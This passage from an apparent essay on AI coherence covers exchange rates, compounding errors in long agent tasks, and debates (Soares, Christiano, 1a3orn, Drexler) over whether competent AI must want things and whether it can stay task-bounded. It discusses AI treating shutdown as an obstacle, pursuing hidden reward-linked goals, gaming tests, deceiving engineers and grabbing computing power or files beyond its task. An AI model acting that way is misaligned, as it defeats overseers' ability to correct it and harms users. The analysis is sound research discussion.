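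The number λ is an exchange rate between hours and defects. If λ is 2, the AI behaves as if an hour were worth two defects, so it should skip any work, in any module, that removes fewer than two defects per hour.

The same reasoning produces exchange rates between two things the user scores separately, as it did for days and dollars at the two building sites.

### The hospital budget

Yudkowsky makes this argument in his essay using the example of a hospital. The example comes from a psychology experiment in 2000, in which people read about Robert, an administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants got angry at Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives Robert a $100 million budget and a long list of options. The transplant saves one life for $1 million, a dialysis machine saves three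 for $100,000, and training nurses in hygiene saves an expected 100 for $10,000.

Suppose Robert wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each have saved three lives, 29 more people die than necessary. To avoid all such losses, he must act as if a life had the same price in every spending decision, funding whatever costs less per life and refusing whatever costs more. This price exists only because his budget is limited, so a dollar spent on one patient can't be spent on another.

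Economists had known about such cut-offs since at least Weinstein and Zeckhauser's *Critical ratios and efficient allocation* (1973). A planner with two limits, such as money and nurses' hours, must assign a value to a unit of each.

Robert does not need to have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, and the list has nothing in between, his choices fit any price between the two. He may find the idea of a price repugnant and just move money around in the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else.

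He might also value a child's life above an older person's. The total number of lives then no longer measures his success, but his choices can still conflict. Suppose he gives up eight older patients to save two children, then twice gives up one child to save two older patients. Overall, he has saved no additional children and has lost four older patients.

When options are large and indivisible, Robert may settle for one that costs more per life. With $4 million left, for example, he can't afford an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million, so he may choose one that saves eight for $4 million. Yudkowsky treats this as a minor exception, since Robert still buys the best options he can afford.

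When the user scores two things, an efficient allocation implies a consistent exchange rate between them if the AI can divide its effort finely, but not always if it can't. Suppose an AI has only three plans. One fixes ten crashes and no display errors, another fixes ten display errors and no crashes, and the last fixes four of each. The last plan is efficient because neither of the others beats it on both counts. Yet at any exchange rate, at least one of the others scores higher. If the AI could split its time evenly between the first two plans, it would fix five of each, and fixing four of each would no longer be efficient.

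### How errors add up over a long task

An AI can allocate its hours perfectly and still fail because it makes mistakes. If a task has *n* necessary steps and the AI cannot fix mistakes, it must get every step right the first time. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, this probability is about 37% when the AI is 99% reliable per step, and about 90% when it is 99.9% reliable.

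Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the number of steps, *H*, at which a model's chance of success has fallen to *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For an even chance of success, *H* is about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable and about 693 when each is 99.9% reliable. Raising per-step reliability by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

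The same idea works with time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

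Under Ord's hypothesis, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only between a sixth and a quarter as long. In 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length can't establish this either, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that for half of all tasks the agent's chance of success halves with every hour of length, and for the other half it halves with every four hours. The overall success rate is then 28% for four-hour tasks and 13% for eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, the eight-hour rate would be 28% squared, or about 8%. The agent therefore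 seems to become less likely to fail as it works, even though its risk is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Repeated runs of the same task give better evidence, because differences in difficulty between tasks make runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The steps aren't fully independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers and had them keep a running total, so the task required no planning. Models made more mistakes after the researchers planted errors in their earlier answers, although models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this. Zhao ran four experiments on two open models and found that requesting twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. So *p* can depend on *n*. If a model is 99% reliable per step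 on short jobs but only 98% reliable per step on a job of 100 steps, its chance of finishing that job is 13% instead of 37%.

### Catching mistakes

The formula *p*ⁿ fits tasks in which one mistake ruins everything after it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) includes a cipher exercise in which a single misapplied edit made every later step wrong. A programmer who breaks something can usually notice and fix it, so the calculation for programming is very different.

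Suppose the AI checks each step as it goes. The check catches a fraction *c* of mistakes, never rejects correct work, and sends the AI back to try the step again. Let *r* be the probability that the step ends up right. The AI either succeeds at once, or fails, notices, and is back where it started, so *r* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*cr*. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*c*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, *r* is about 0.999, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Catching nine in ten mistakes therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many mistakes. This requires repeating about one step per task, plus time for checking. Even a check that catches only half the mistakes raises the chance to 60%.

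An AI can be self-defeating if it skips easy checks, though mistakes alone don't make it so. If the user scores only whether the AI completes the task, and checking takes almost no effort, an AI that doesn't check needlessly lowers its chance of success, just as it would by working in the wrong module.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took error correction much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks a language model for each move separately, shows it only the information that the move requires, and repeats the question until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong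 votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps, which means about one error in the whole puzzle and roughly a one in three chance of a perfect run. With *k* = 4, that chance rises to about 99%. Without voting, a model that is wrong 1% of the time would typically fail after about 100 moves. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the puzzle without an error.

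Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time in some position, voting with *k* = 3 lowers that to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discard replies that show signs of confusion, such as bad formatting, before counting the votes. An AI that checks its own work has a similar weakness, because if it misread the instructions, it will probably approve whatever follows from the misreading.

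### What the mathematics leaves open

When the user scores more than one thing, more than one policy can be efficient. An AI that fixes 20 crashes and 60 display errors may be just as efficient as one that fixes 10 crashes and 100 display errors. The policies that no other policy dominates form a frontier, and an efficient AI can follow any of them. This only slightly weakens the argument from usefulness, because an AI on the frontier causes no needless losses.

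Users may also have no complete *u* to give the AI. Someone who orders a website may not know how many days of delay a better design is worth. The AI must still avoid dominated strategies, but it can use any exchange rate between days and quality. It can also use none, like Thornley's agent, which has gaps in its preferences.

Inconsistent users are a bigger problem. Suppose a client pays an AI to change a page from blue to green, then from green to red, then from red back to blue. The AI does each job perfectly, but the client has paid for three jobs and ended up with the original page, so the AI has run a money pump on its own customer. Demand for results can make an AI only as coherent as the orders it receives. That weakens the argument where tastes shift, but not much for bridges and invoices, because customers rarely change their minds about wanting them.

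The most important gap is that the restriction places no limit on effects outside *Z*, because histories with the same result have the same utility. If *Z* counts only defects, an AI can remove them by deleting the features that contain them, and it can copy the customer's files to another server without losing any utility. If extra computing power would help it find more defects, the utility function favours acquiring that power, whoever owns it. And if *Z* is the number of tests that the program passes, a defect hidden from the tests still counts as removed.

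A user can add entries to *Z* for deleted features, copied files or borrowed computers, but only for effects that somebody has thought of and can observe. This limit does not affect the argument's conclusion, which concerns only the results that users score. But the usual worries about powerful AI are largely about effects that users did not think to score, and an AI's coherence about *Z* is no evidence that it will be careful about those effects.

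Efficiency also doesn't show that a system has preferences. A programmer can write a few lines of code that solve the Towers of Hanoi in the fewest possible moves, for any number of discs, yet the program doesn't want the discs on the third peg in any interesting sense. A lookup table with the right move for each of the 3,486,784,401 legal positions of 20 discs would do equally well.

Nobody could write such a table for running a company, because nobody could list all the situations in advance. A system that runs a company well has to work out many of its moves as it goes. But it could do so by following a procedure that someone else designed, with the goal built into the procedure and no preference in the model that carries out the steps. This possibility doesn't affect a claim about behaviour, but concluding that the AI itself prefers the result requires a further premise about how the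 system produces its efficient behaviour.

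## Whether the model itself must want the result

Nate Soares thinks this further premise is close to a tautology. In his 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he claims that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. He was answering people who noticed that language models did not seem to want much and asked when researchers who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. He replied that these models were also bad at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project or a book series with lots of foreshadowing. He expected both facts to change together. If an AI began to succeed at such tasks without seeming to want more, he would consider that a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise.

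Soares means wanting "in the behaviorist sense". As in his later book with Yudkowsky, wanting refers to goal-directed behaviour that keeps reaching an outcome despite obstacles, and it implies nothing about feelings. He gives an example that he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

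### Returning to the target

His reason is that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan everything in advance, just as nobody could write a lookup table for running a company. Suppose a biologist has to run 20 experiments in a row, each with ten possible results. A complete plan would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of results, while a biologist who looks at each result before choosing the next experiment makes only 20 choices. Surprising results in biology often require a new theory, so the plan's author would also have to invent theories for results that never occur.

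In an earlier comment, which a participant quoted under the post, Soares described a reasoner as a way of compressing such a plan. He thought that an AI asked for the whole plan would either fail to find one, run out of time and memory, recommend running a reasoner as events unfold, or offer to advise on one action at a time if people kept telling it what had happened.

Success depends on returning to the same target after every obstacle, because a system that switched targets each time would seldom reach the one it started with. Soares thinks it is no accident that evolution gave people lasting wants. Someone who wants a good meal will look for other food if hunters have wiped out the usual prey.

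This is a good argument that the target of a long task must be stored somewhere, but it need not be stored in the AI. It could be written on a sheet of paper taped to the machine, as long as the machine reads it after every step.

Wanting in the behaviourist sense comes in degrees, and Soares grants that a good chess program has some of it, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent moves. A commenter objected that the program does nothing if you flip the board over or swap the pieces around. So either the program wants to win in Soares's sense, and knowing that an AI wants something does little to help us predict how it will behave in the world, or it doesn't, and an AI can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

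The first option seems right for chess. The program handles any obstacle that the rules allow very well and has no response to others. The rules of chess fix in advance what can go wrong, but nothing does that for founding a company, so an AI that could found one would have to handle a much wider range of obstacles, though not every possible one. Another commenter suggested a way to measure this range. If an AI succeeds with probability *p*, the obstacles it can't overcome must have a combined probability of at most 1 − *p*.

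Soares's second claim is that an AI need not want what its developers trained it to achieve. He says he gives even less argument for this claim than for the first. His example is human evolution. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans wanted to pass on as many genes as possible. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, all of which used to go along with passing on genes. Soares expects an AI to want a similar tangle of things that went along with success in training.

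It would be hard for a customer to detect an AI whose real target is only correlated with finished bridges. The AI will finish bridges for as long as the correlation holds, so buyers have no reason to select against it.

Soares concludes that a system built to surmount obstacles would treat people who tried to shut it down as one more obstacle. The calculation about obstacles shows that this doesn't follow from success alone. If people try to stop an AI in one job out of a hundred, and it always lets them, it can still finish 99% of its jobs. The conclusion also depends on assuming that an AI which learns to get round most obstacles will learn to get round people trying to stop it.

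Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He thought the post's main insight was that the same observation can be good news to some people and bad news to others. People worried about AI risk are glad that language models don't seem to try hard at long-term goals, while an investor who would like an AI to found and run companies sees this as a fault to fix. Byrnes called the insight important but not remotely new, and denied that it shows that people are doomed. An AI could want both to finish its project and to act with integrity, as people can, and the desire for integrity could win whenever the two conflicted.

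### Asked for X, asked for Y

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thought that Soares had overstated the connection. He wrote that if a system is good at saying which action would produce the most X on average, it is still unclear whether the system wants X. That depends on what happens when someone asks it about Y. If its answers then serve Y, it may not want X at all and may only be good at working out which actions lead to which consequences.

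Let *f*(X, *h*) be the action that the system chooses when someone has asked for X and the history is *h*. In a planner of Christiano's kind, the actions *f*(X, *h*) serve X and the actions *f*(Y, *h*) serve Y. A system that itself wants Z chooses actions that serve Z whatever anyone asks for. If the request happens to be Z, the two systems can act alike, however long the task and however many obstacles come up. We therefore can't tell them apart by seeing them succeed at one long task, but we can by changing the request, unless the second system is hiding what it wants.

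Christiano then argued that Soares's reasoning uses "want" in two senses, and he called the move from one to the other a sleight of hand. If wanting just means adapting to obstacles, then an AI that achieves a long task wanted to achieve it by definition. But the next step in the usual argument about risk is that an AI which wants something will undermine people's tests and safety measures, and that step requires that people can't control or test for what the AI wants. If an AI pursues X only because its prompt asks for X, people can change what it wants by writing a different prompt.

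Christiano also thought that the language models of 2023 already met Soares's definition. A model asked to achieve X would try, suggest ways around obstacles, and often succeed if it had the right equipment attached. So he did not understand what Soares meant by saying that these models showed little sign of wanting. The people Soares was answering knew that a prompt could make a model pursue an outcome. Their point was that models seemed to have no preferences about their own training and no preferences that stayed the same over time.

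Christiano expected uncontrolled wants to come from a different source. He thought a system that earns high reward in many kinds of training situation is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanied it. He expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent in general, with no special connection to long tasks, so every new language model provides some evidence about it. Since the models of 2023 were getting better at longer and longer tasks without showing such wants, he thought it obvious that people who had expected otherwise should adjust their views.

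The charge of equivocation is fair when someone infers directly from an AI's competence that it is dangerous. It does not undermine the argument from usefulness, because that argument's conclusion is about results and also holds for an AI that anyone can redirect with a new prompt.

### Whether a controllable want is still a want

Kokotajlo, whose view is close to Soares's, accepted most of what Christiano said but denied that it was an objection. He placed wanting on a spectrum. A language model moves along it when developers train it with human feedback, and moves further when they put it in a scaffold like AutoGPT, a 2023 program that repeatedly prompted a model to work towards a goal. Kokotajlo wrote that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe but would still want things, and that Soares had not claimed in his title that the wants are hidden or uncontrollable.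 He preferred to establish that ability at long tasks goes with wanting before arguing about how well people will be able to see and control the wants.

He was told that there would then be little reason to read Soares's post. It would be simpler to show people language-model agents achieving goals, and to add that more competent agents would be frightening if they wanted something that conflicted with what people want. Kokotajlo replied that this was almost exactly the pitch he had been giving. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about control.

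Another rejoinder relied on Soares's second claim. A participant had remarked that people can come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that this changes the question from whether one can do X without wanting anything to whether one can do X without wanting a particular thing, Y. Soares agrees that the second is nearly always possible. But someone who writes out such a plan to answer a question still wants to answer it, usually for the sake of something else, and an AI that could answer hard and varied enough questions would probably have further goals too. This last step is weak because people have further goals from their lives before the question came up, and it would take separate evidence to show that something similar holds for a model.

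Soares's argument about unplannable tasks also came up as a reply to Christiano. According to that reply, if no AI can write the full plan at the outset, the job needs a reasoner that keeps working as events unfold. But a person or a short program can supply the goal X and ask the model after every new event which action best serves it. Asking a hundred times gives the model no more reason to want X than asking once.

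Developers could train a model for that arrangement. In one proposal, for an objective that takes six months, a person reviews an hour of the AI's work and rates how good it seems for the objective, and developers train the AI on these ratings alone. Such an AI would be more likely to want actions that its rater approves of than a result six months away. It might perform worse than an AI trained on the final results, but training on results that take months is very expensive anyway.

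Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave two reasons why the agents of 2023 posed no risk from hidden objectives. People had written the prompts and scaffolds that kept the agents on course, and anyone could read an agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. Greenblatt added that this would no longer hold if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' power came from it. Another participant thought this quite likely, because early adopters who trained their own agents this way would visibly benefit. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so Greenblatt's reassurance doesn't carry over to current agents, and experiments are now needed to determine whether a model wants only what its prompt specifies.

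### Designing a rocket in one go

Even someone who accepts Soares's mechanism for projects might doubt that it applies to design. One commenter made this objection about rocket ships and nanofactories. Carrying out a plan means responding to surprises, but a design might come out in one sweep, as an answer from a language model often does. Human engineers would write a specification, the AI would return a design, and the engineers would build a prototype, notice what they had forgotten to specify and ask again. (Strictly, a language model passes its text through the network once for every word or part of a word, so even a short answer takes many passes.)

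The one danger the commenter saw was that this arrangement would favour designs that trick the engineers into thinking they got what they wanted. But it would favour them only weakly, because the AI would just be working to a specification and would have no stake in what the engineers did next.

As the commenter understood him, Yudkowsky thinks such a system is implausible, or at least won't be the first that people build. An engineer tries an idea, sees it fail, either in the workshop or in imagination, and tries another. Dealing with surprises in the world has the same structure, so an AI that can design rockets would already have the skill that Soares describes. The commenter answered that a big enough network might do by trained intuition what people can do only by reflection, and that this looked more plausible as language models improved.

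The models that now do best on hard technical problems write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and drop approaches that fail. This favours Yudkowsky's description of how design works. But these models keep returning to a target only until the answer ends, and the target is still the one in the request.

A similar dispute concerned oracles, systems that only answer questions. One commenter saw no reason why an oracle could not exist, or why it could not design a fusion power plant and give instructions for getting the materials and managing the project. Another was scared of an oracle that good. Because it could not watch events and adapt, it would have to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans at least as well as an agent, and it might do so by running something like an agent in simulation. This commenter concluded that wanting in the behaviourist sense may be the wrong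 property to worry about, since it depends on how people connect an AI to the world and not on how the AI thinks.

### The predictions

Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do until it started to want things, and to say what would change his mind. He guessed that Soares would pick something like going to the moon, and would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster.

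A participant answered on Soares's behalf with a test Soares had proposed in a different discussion. The test is to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with the indirect answers AI safety researchers later reached, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. Soares did not expect the next generation of models to pass, and he admitted that the test measures the relevant ability only tangentially. It would show whether a model can come up with a deep idea that its training text lacks, but a model could do so on request, in the way Christiano described, without wanting anything afterwards.

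The most definite forecast came from a commenter who saw no reason to accept Soares's reasoning and wanted predictions that could distinguish it from rival theories. The commenter expected AIs to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without pursuing goals across different situations. They gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with randomly selected novels from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who did not know which book was which, or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70% of the time on similar work. If AI met this standard, the commenter was 85% confident that AIs basically as tool-like as GPT-4 could do so, which makes the probability of both about 60%.

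The date has passed, and nobody seems to have published a comparison on those terms. *AutoFiction* (2026), a project that hosts 41 AI-generated books and collects readers' reviews and comments, notes that most tests of AI creative writing use short pieces and so provide little evidence about whole books. Its first readers found interesting descriptions and concepts in the novels but also had reservations. Reviews and reading times can't replace a blind comparison with books from a shop.

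The evidence for short fiction is more favourable to AI. *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing* concludes that AI can apparently outperform professional writers at flash fiction (very short stories), at least for undiscerning readers. It attributes this mostly to how bad the professionals' stories were, and notes that novels require very different skills. A critic who had just begun reading the results of *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* found them neither slop nor especially good, and added that much human fiction is the same. That comparison is relevant because the forecast was that AI would match an ordinary novel, not a great one. Even so, the evidence doesn't establish that AI had met this standard by the deadline, and the forecast remains unresolved.

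A good result for the novels would have settled only half of the matter. Other participants objected that the disagreement was almost entirely about the term "tool-like", which nobody had defined. One thought that researchers would need many more insights before they could say which systems are tools and which are agents. The forecaster replied that a bet needs only judges. The bettors could ask several AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things, and call the bet off if the answer was unclear. The forecaster also pointed out that Soares must have observed something to judge that GPT did not want much. That is a fair reply, because anyone who can observe that a model lacks wants should be able to say what it would look like if it had them.

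The same commenter predicted that by the deadline someone would offer a new defence of views like Soares's and that a range of people would still not change their minds. Soares and Yudkowsky's book, published in 2025, fulfilled the first part of the prediction.

### Tangled minds and orderly processes

1a3orn objects to a stronger idea than Soares's, namely that the drive to build capable AI will inevitably produce minds with a single end. "Unity of purpose" is a better name for what 1a3orn calls coherence. A mind with unity of purpose has no conflicting drives, does not want many things with unclear connections between them, and always acts for the same ends.

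One of 1a3orn's reasons is an analogy with people. Someone who wants to be able to do more in the world tries to earn money, befriends powerful people or takes courses, while someone who wants unity of purpose takes long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted, takes psychedelic mushrooms or tries very different things to see which they like. These two kinds of activity have little in common and sometimes interfere with each other. 1a3orn adds that the search for unity of purpose can take up a whole life, and that some people who pursue it accomplish nothing else.

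1a3orn gives two further reasons, which apply more directly to AI, to doubt that more intelligent minds are more coherent. The first is that a mind must know and change itself to have a unified purpose, but mostly needs to know the world to be capable, and limited computing power forces a tradeoff between the two. The second is that every intelligent thing so far, human or artificial, learned an enormous amount from others, through examples and rewards, before it could reflect on any of it. This leaves a tangle of habits that different situations trigger, and even the mind that has them can't see how they fit together. 1a3orn doesn't consider any of these arguments conclusive and would give them up for evidence from real minds that greater intelligence brings greater coherence, but knows of none.

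The first commenter to reply said that coherence mostly means not acting against your own goals, and that someone who wants a complicated mixture of things, including enough leisure to avoid burning out, can be perfectly coherent. By that standard, most effective people are coherent most of the time. The argument from usefulness relies on roughly this sense of coherence, so 1a3orn's objection doesn't weaken it. The objection does count against the further inference that an AI that does its jobs well has one goal of its own.

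A second critic defended the further step, observing that anyone who spends 20 minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers is extremely coherent the whole time, and asking why a structure like that could not come to govern a whole mind. 1a3orn answered that it could, but that nobody had explained why training that does not aim for this would produce it.

The critic's explanation involved two ferrets that operate a person like a robot. One wants to argue on an internet forum, and the other wants bagels. The first makes the robot drop a box of 100 bagels so that it can argue for five minutes, and the second sells the robot's phone for $10 to buy three bagels. Each ends up with less than it could have had. So they would do better to cooperate, and the robot would then behave as if it were maximising something like the smaller of

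*c*₁ × bagels and *c*₂ × hours of argument,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants that reflect the terms of their deal.

The argument works for ferrets that share a robot, can see what they are losing and can strike a deal. The critic does something similar by leaving the phone outside the bedroom to avoid browsing at midnight. A language model's habits are less able to make such a deal. When one model writes competing bids for two contractors, neither run has any information about the other, and neither could bind the other even if it did. 1a3orn also doubted that it makes sense to say such habits have goals.

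1a3orn was the first to raise the idea behind this argument, and it was a large concession. Perhaps a model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not become more coherent as the model becomes more capable, but any process that uses the model to reach some end has to be coherent about that end. 1a3orn found this more plausible, though not inevitable, and basically agreed when Ruthenis argued that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than minds. 1a3orn suggested that this would be good news if right, because many accounts of AI risk assume that the weights themselves come to have consistent goals.

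### Weights, runs and companies

Anyone who says that an AI is coherent has to say what "the AI" refers to. It could be the weights, which thousands of customers may be using at once. It could be a single run, in which the weights process one instruction and everything that has happened since. Or it could be the whole system, including the scaffold and the people who set its tasks and check its work.

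The case for saying that the model itself wants the result is weakest when "the model" means its weights. One researcher in the discussion under 1a3orn's post described experiments on keeping secrets. The researcher guessed that if you trained a model, on fairly diverse examples, to deny knowing how the 2024 US elections turned out, someone who did not know the results could still reliably get them out of it. The researcher also saw no reason why smarter models should be much better at keeping the secret. A model that denies something in one conversation and reveals it in the next is not consistently keeping a secret across its runs, though it may be excellent at each task it is given a reason to finish.

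1a3orn noted that models mostly try to do whatever the current instruction says, and don't ask for extra tasks, persuade people to hand over more, or try to get into situations where they will receive more. A system that wanted as many results as possible to match what someone asked for would have reason to seek out more instructions, and easier ones. The models' behaviour is therefore evidence against calling the weights coherent about outcomes, even if the outcome includes the instruction. 1a3orn thinks following the current instruction is both why models are useful and what their behaviour is likely to converge on.

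Another participant disagreed, saying that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to like completing tasks in general, and cited experiments in which models showed preferences that extended beyond a single run. If that is right, training can give a model some lasting wants, but the demand for finished tasks still doesn't require the model to have them.

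At the other extreme, a whole system can pursue a result that no model inside it wants. A commenter on Soares's post used the example of a calculator. You can describe a calculator as coherent about its sums, but it isn't useful to describe it as having preferences about the world beyond them. If it is built into a larger machine that does have such preferences, such as a program that trades shares for profit, the program as a whole pursues money, but the calculator inside it is still the same tool.

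The commenter thought that the same could be true of a language model inside a scaffold. The model has no goals in the outside world, but the scaffold repeatedly prompts it for ways to make progress towards one. Harder problems push developers to let the whole system deal with more obstacles by itself, which gives it more power to act each time. They could end up with a dangerous optimiser without ever having trained a network that wants anything. Learning that the model wants nothing is therefore not very reassuring unless someone has also examined the system around it.

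Companies work in a similar way. In the discussion with Christiano and Kokotajlo, Greenblatt compared a language-model agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term and keeps redirecting the work. A firm can spend ten years building a railway with staff who mostly care about this week's tasks and getting paid, because the plan, the managers and the payroll together keep the work directed at the railway. A firm also doesn't have to be especially orderly to succeed. One participant in a related discussion remarked that Google is probably less coherent now, in the sense of being well orchestrated, than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is far more capable.

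Some of the goals inside such a system are temporary. Another participant thought that many human wants come and go like an apple-pie business that forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without anyone aiming to make pies forever. Somebody objected that the pie makers wanted money, status and security all along, and that those wants persist. Both can be right, since a business can have a temporary goal even if its owners' wants are lasting.

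Where the target is stored makes no difference to a customer as long as the railway gets built, but it matters a great deal to anyone who might need to change the target. A person can read and rewrite a target in a prompt or a company's plan, but to change one in the weights, somebody has to discover that it is there and then retrain the model.

The argument from usefulness directly supports coherence in the whole system, because the whole system delivers the result. It supports coherence in a run to the extent that the model, rather than a person or a scaffold, corrects deviations from the target. Developers who want less supervision have a reason to have the model make more of these corrections during the run.

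How much of this coherence reaches the weights depends partly on how long a run lasts and what it leaves behind. A critic of 1a3orn pointed to a fictional scenario in which an AI with many conflicting habits deals with them by building a successor whose single goal is to make the world safe for the AI that built it. 1a3orn replied that the AI in that story is in effect one very long run, and that developers don't need to join their runs together in this way. An agent that ran for many times longer than it had in training might well drift from its purpose, but it might just as well stop making sense. The critic thought runs would not stay separate, because AI companies are openly trying to build models that keep learning from their work. 1a3orn agreed that if runs did not stay separate, at least a little more pessimism would be justified.

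## Whether competence can stay within one task

An AI could persistently pursue an assigned result and still be indifferent to everything else. If assigned to get a railway built, for example, it would do so without trying to take over the railway company, and it would stop work when the line opened. Such a system is task-bounded, meaning that it keeps to one assigned task, the permitted methods and the task's duration. If task-bounded systems can do everything that people want from AI, the argument from usefulness may be sound and still be of little help in judging danger, because the coherence it predicts would not extend beyond the assigned task.

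### Services with a limited scope

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which advanced AI consists of many services instead of one all-purpose agent. One service might translate books, another might design circuits, and another might develop new services on request. Each would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

Drexler was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that a wide range of final goals would lead a capable agent to preserve itself, become more intelligent and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. In Drexler's view, this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent would not widen that goal. If it tried to acquire a data centre first,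 the user would wait longer for the translation. Developers who train for speed and low cost can therefore remove such detours and the planning that leads to them.

An AI system can be limited to one task and still have broad knowledge. A good AI translator needs to know about sport, history and molecular biology, and Drexler sees no reason why this knowledge should widen its task.

But a task needs a limit on effort as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointing out, around 1990, that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible chess could use every resource within reach as chess-playing machinery. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, includes a limit on effort in its definition. A task-directed AI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort,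 and it must not keep ranking the outcome higher as it puts in more effort. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an AI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill every place it could ever reach with pink cars.

Even a target that is either met or missed doesn't limit effort by itself. Suppose that an unchecked program certainly contains a serious fault, and that every hour of checking halves the chance that one remains. After *h* hours, the chance of success is

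1 − 2⁻ʰ.

The chance of success never reaches 1, so an AI that only maximises that chance will keep checking forever. Suppose a working program is worth $10,000 and an hour of checking costs $20. The eighth hour adds about $39 of expected value and the ninth adds just under $20, so an AI that accounts for the cost stops after eight hours, with a 99.6% chance of success. If the customer had said that 99% was good enough, the AI would have stopped after seven.

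In both cases, a person supplied the number that sets the limit. The price also has to cover everything the AI can use. If the AI can borrow strangers' computers without being charged, the ninth hour costs it nothing.

The limit also has to hold inside the system. A program could stay within the customer's budget overall while the part that reserves computing time tries to reserve as much of it as possible. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes an AI that tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation.

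AI development since 2019 has made limits on scope harder to rely on. More than four years after Drexler's report, one reader still agreed with many parts of it but thought it had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on general data and then use for many tasks. The same weights may now do translation or bookkeeping, depending on their instructions. Developers can still limit a run through its instructions, tools and budget, but they can't count on the weights being unable to do anything else.

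Supervision also takes more effort as the work gets larger. Yudkowsky's task-directed AI gets its orders from people, who have to connect each short task to their long-term goals. In a comment on Arbital's page, Christiano objected that a person would then have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. People would need help from other AI systems to make those decisions well, and instructing those systems would require more decisions. If every decision requires three more, a single decision leads to 243 at the fifth level down.

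Christiano preferred an AI that asks a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would have said. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to get a cautious AI to make a burrito and report any large side effects it expects than to get an AI to predict people so well that nobody needs to check. Christiano's version would save a lot of human effort, but an AI that predicts its next order is in practice choosing its own tasks, so the limit on its scope depends on how accurate its predictions are.

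### Rules about method

Most employers limit how their staff may get a result, and the staff are still useful. The pseudonymous writer faul_sname made a similar observation in an exchange with Gillen about whether effective agents must be single-minded. As far as faul_sname could see, people who care only about controlling resources don't end up with much more than people who care somewhat and also play golf. Many people also have strong preferences about their immediate actions, such as refusing to lie even when a lie would help them and they are confident nobody would find out. These are process preferences, which concern how something is done, apart from the result.

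Gillen agreed that people sometimes have such preferences, but said that people who acted on nothing else would be pretty useless, because behaviour usually depends on goals about the future to stay on course when new obstacles appear. He gave habits as another example of behaviour that such goals don't drive. faul_sname answered that a rule is different from a habit. Refusing to murder anyone, faul_sname argued, would hardly hinder a person who wanted to get very rich, and it wouldn't help that person to philosophise until they valued one murder at exactly −$28,034,771.91. Gillen accepted constraints of this kind.

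They could agree because a rule and a goal do different jobs. The goal ranks plans by their results, and the rule removes some of the plans. What the rule costs is

*V*(best plan) − *V*(best permitted plan),

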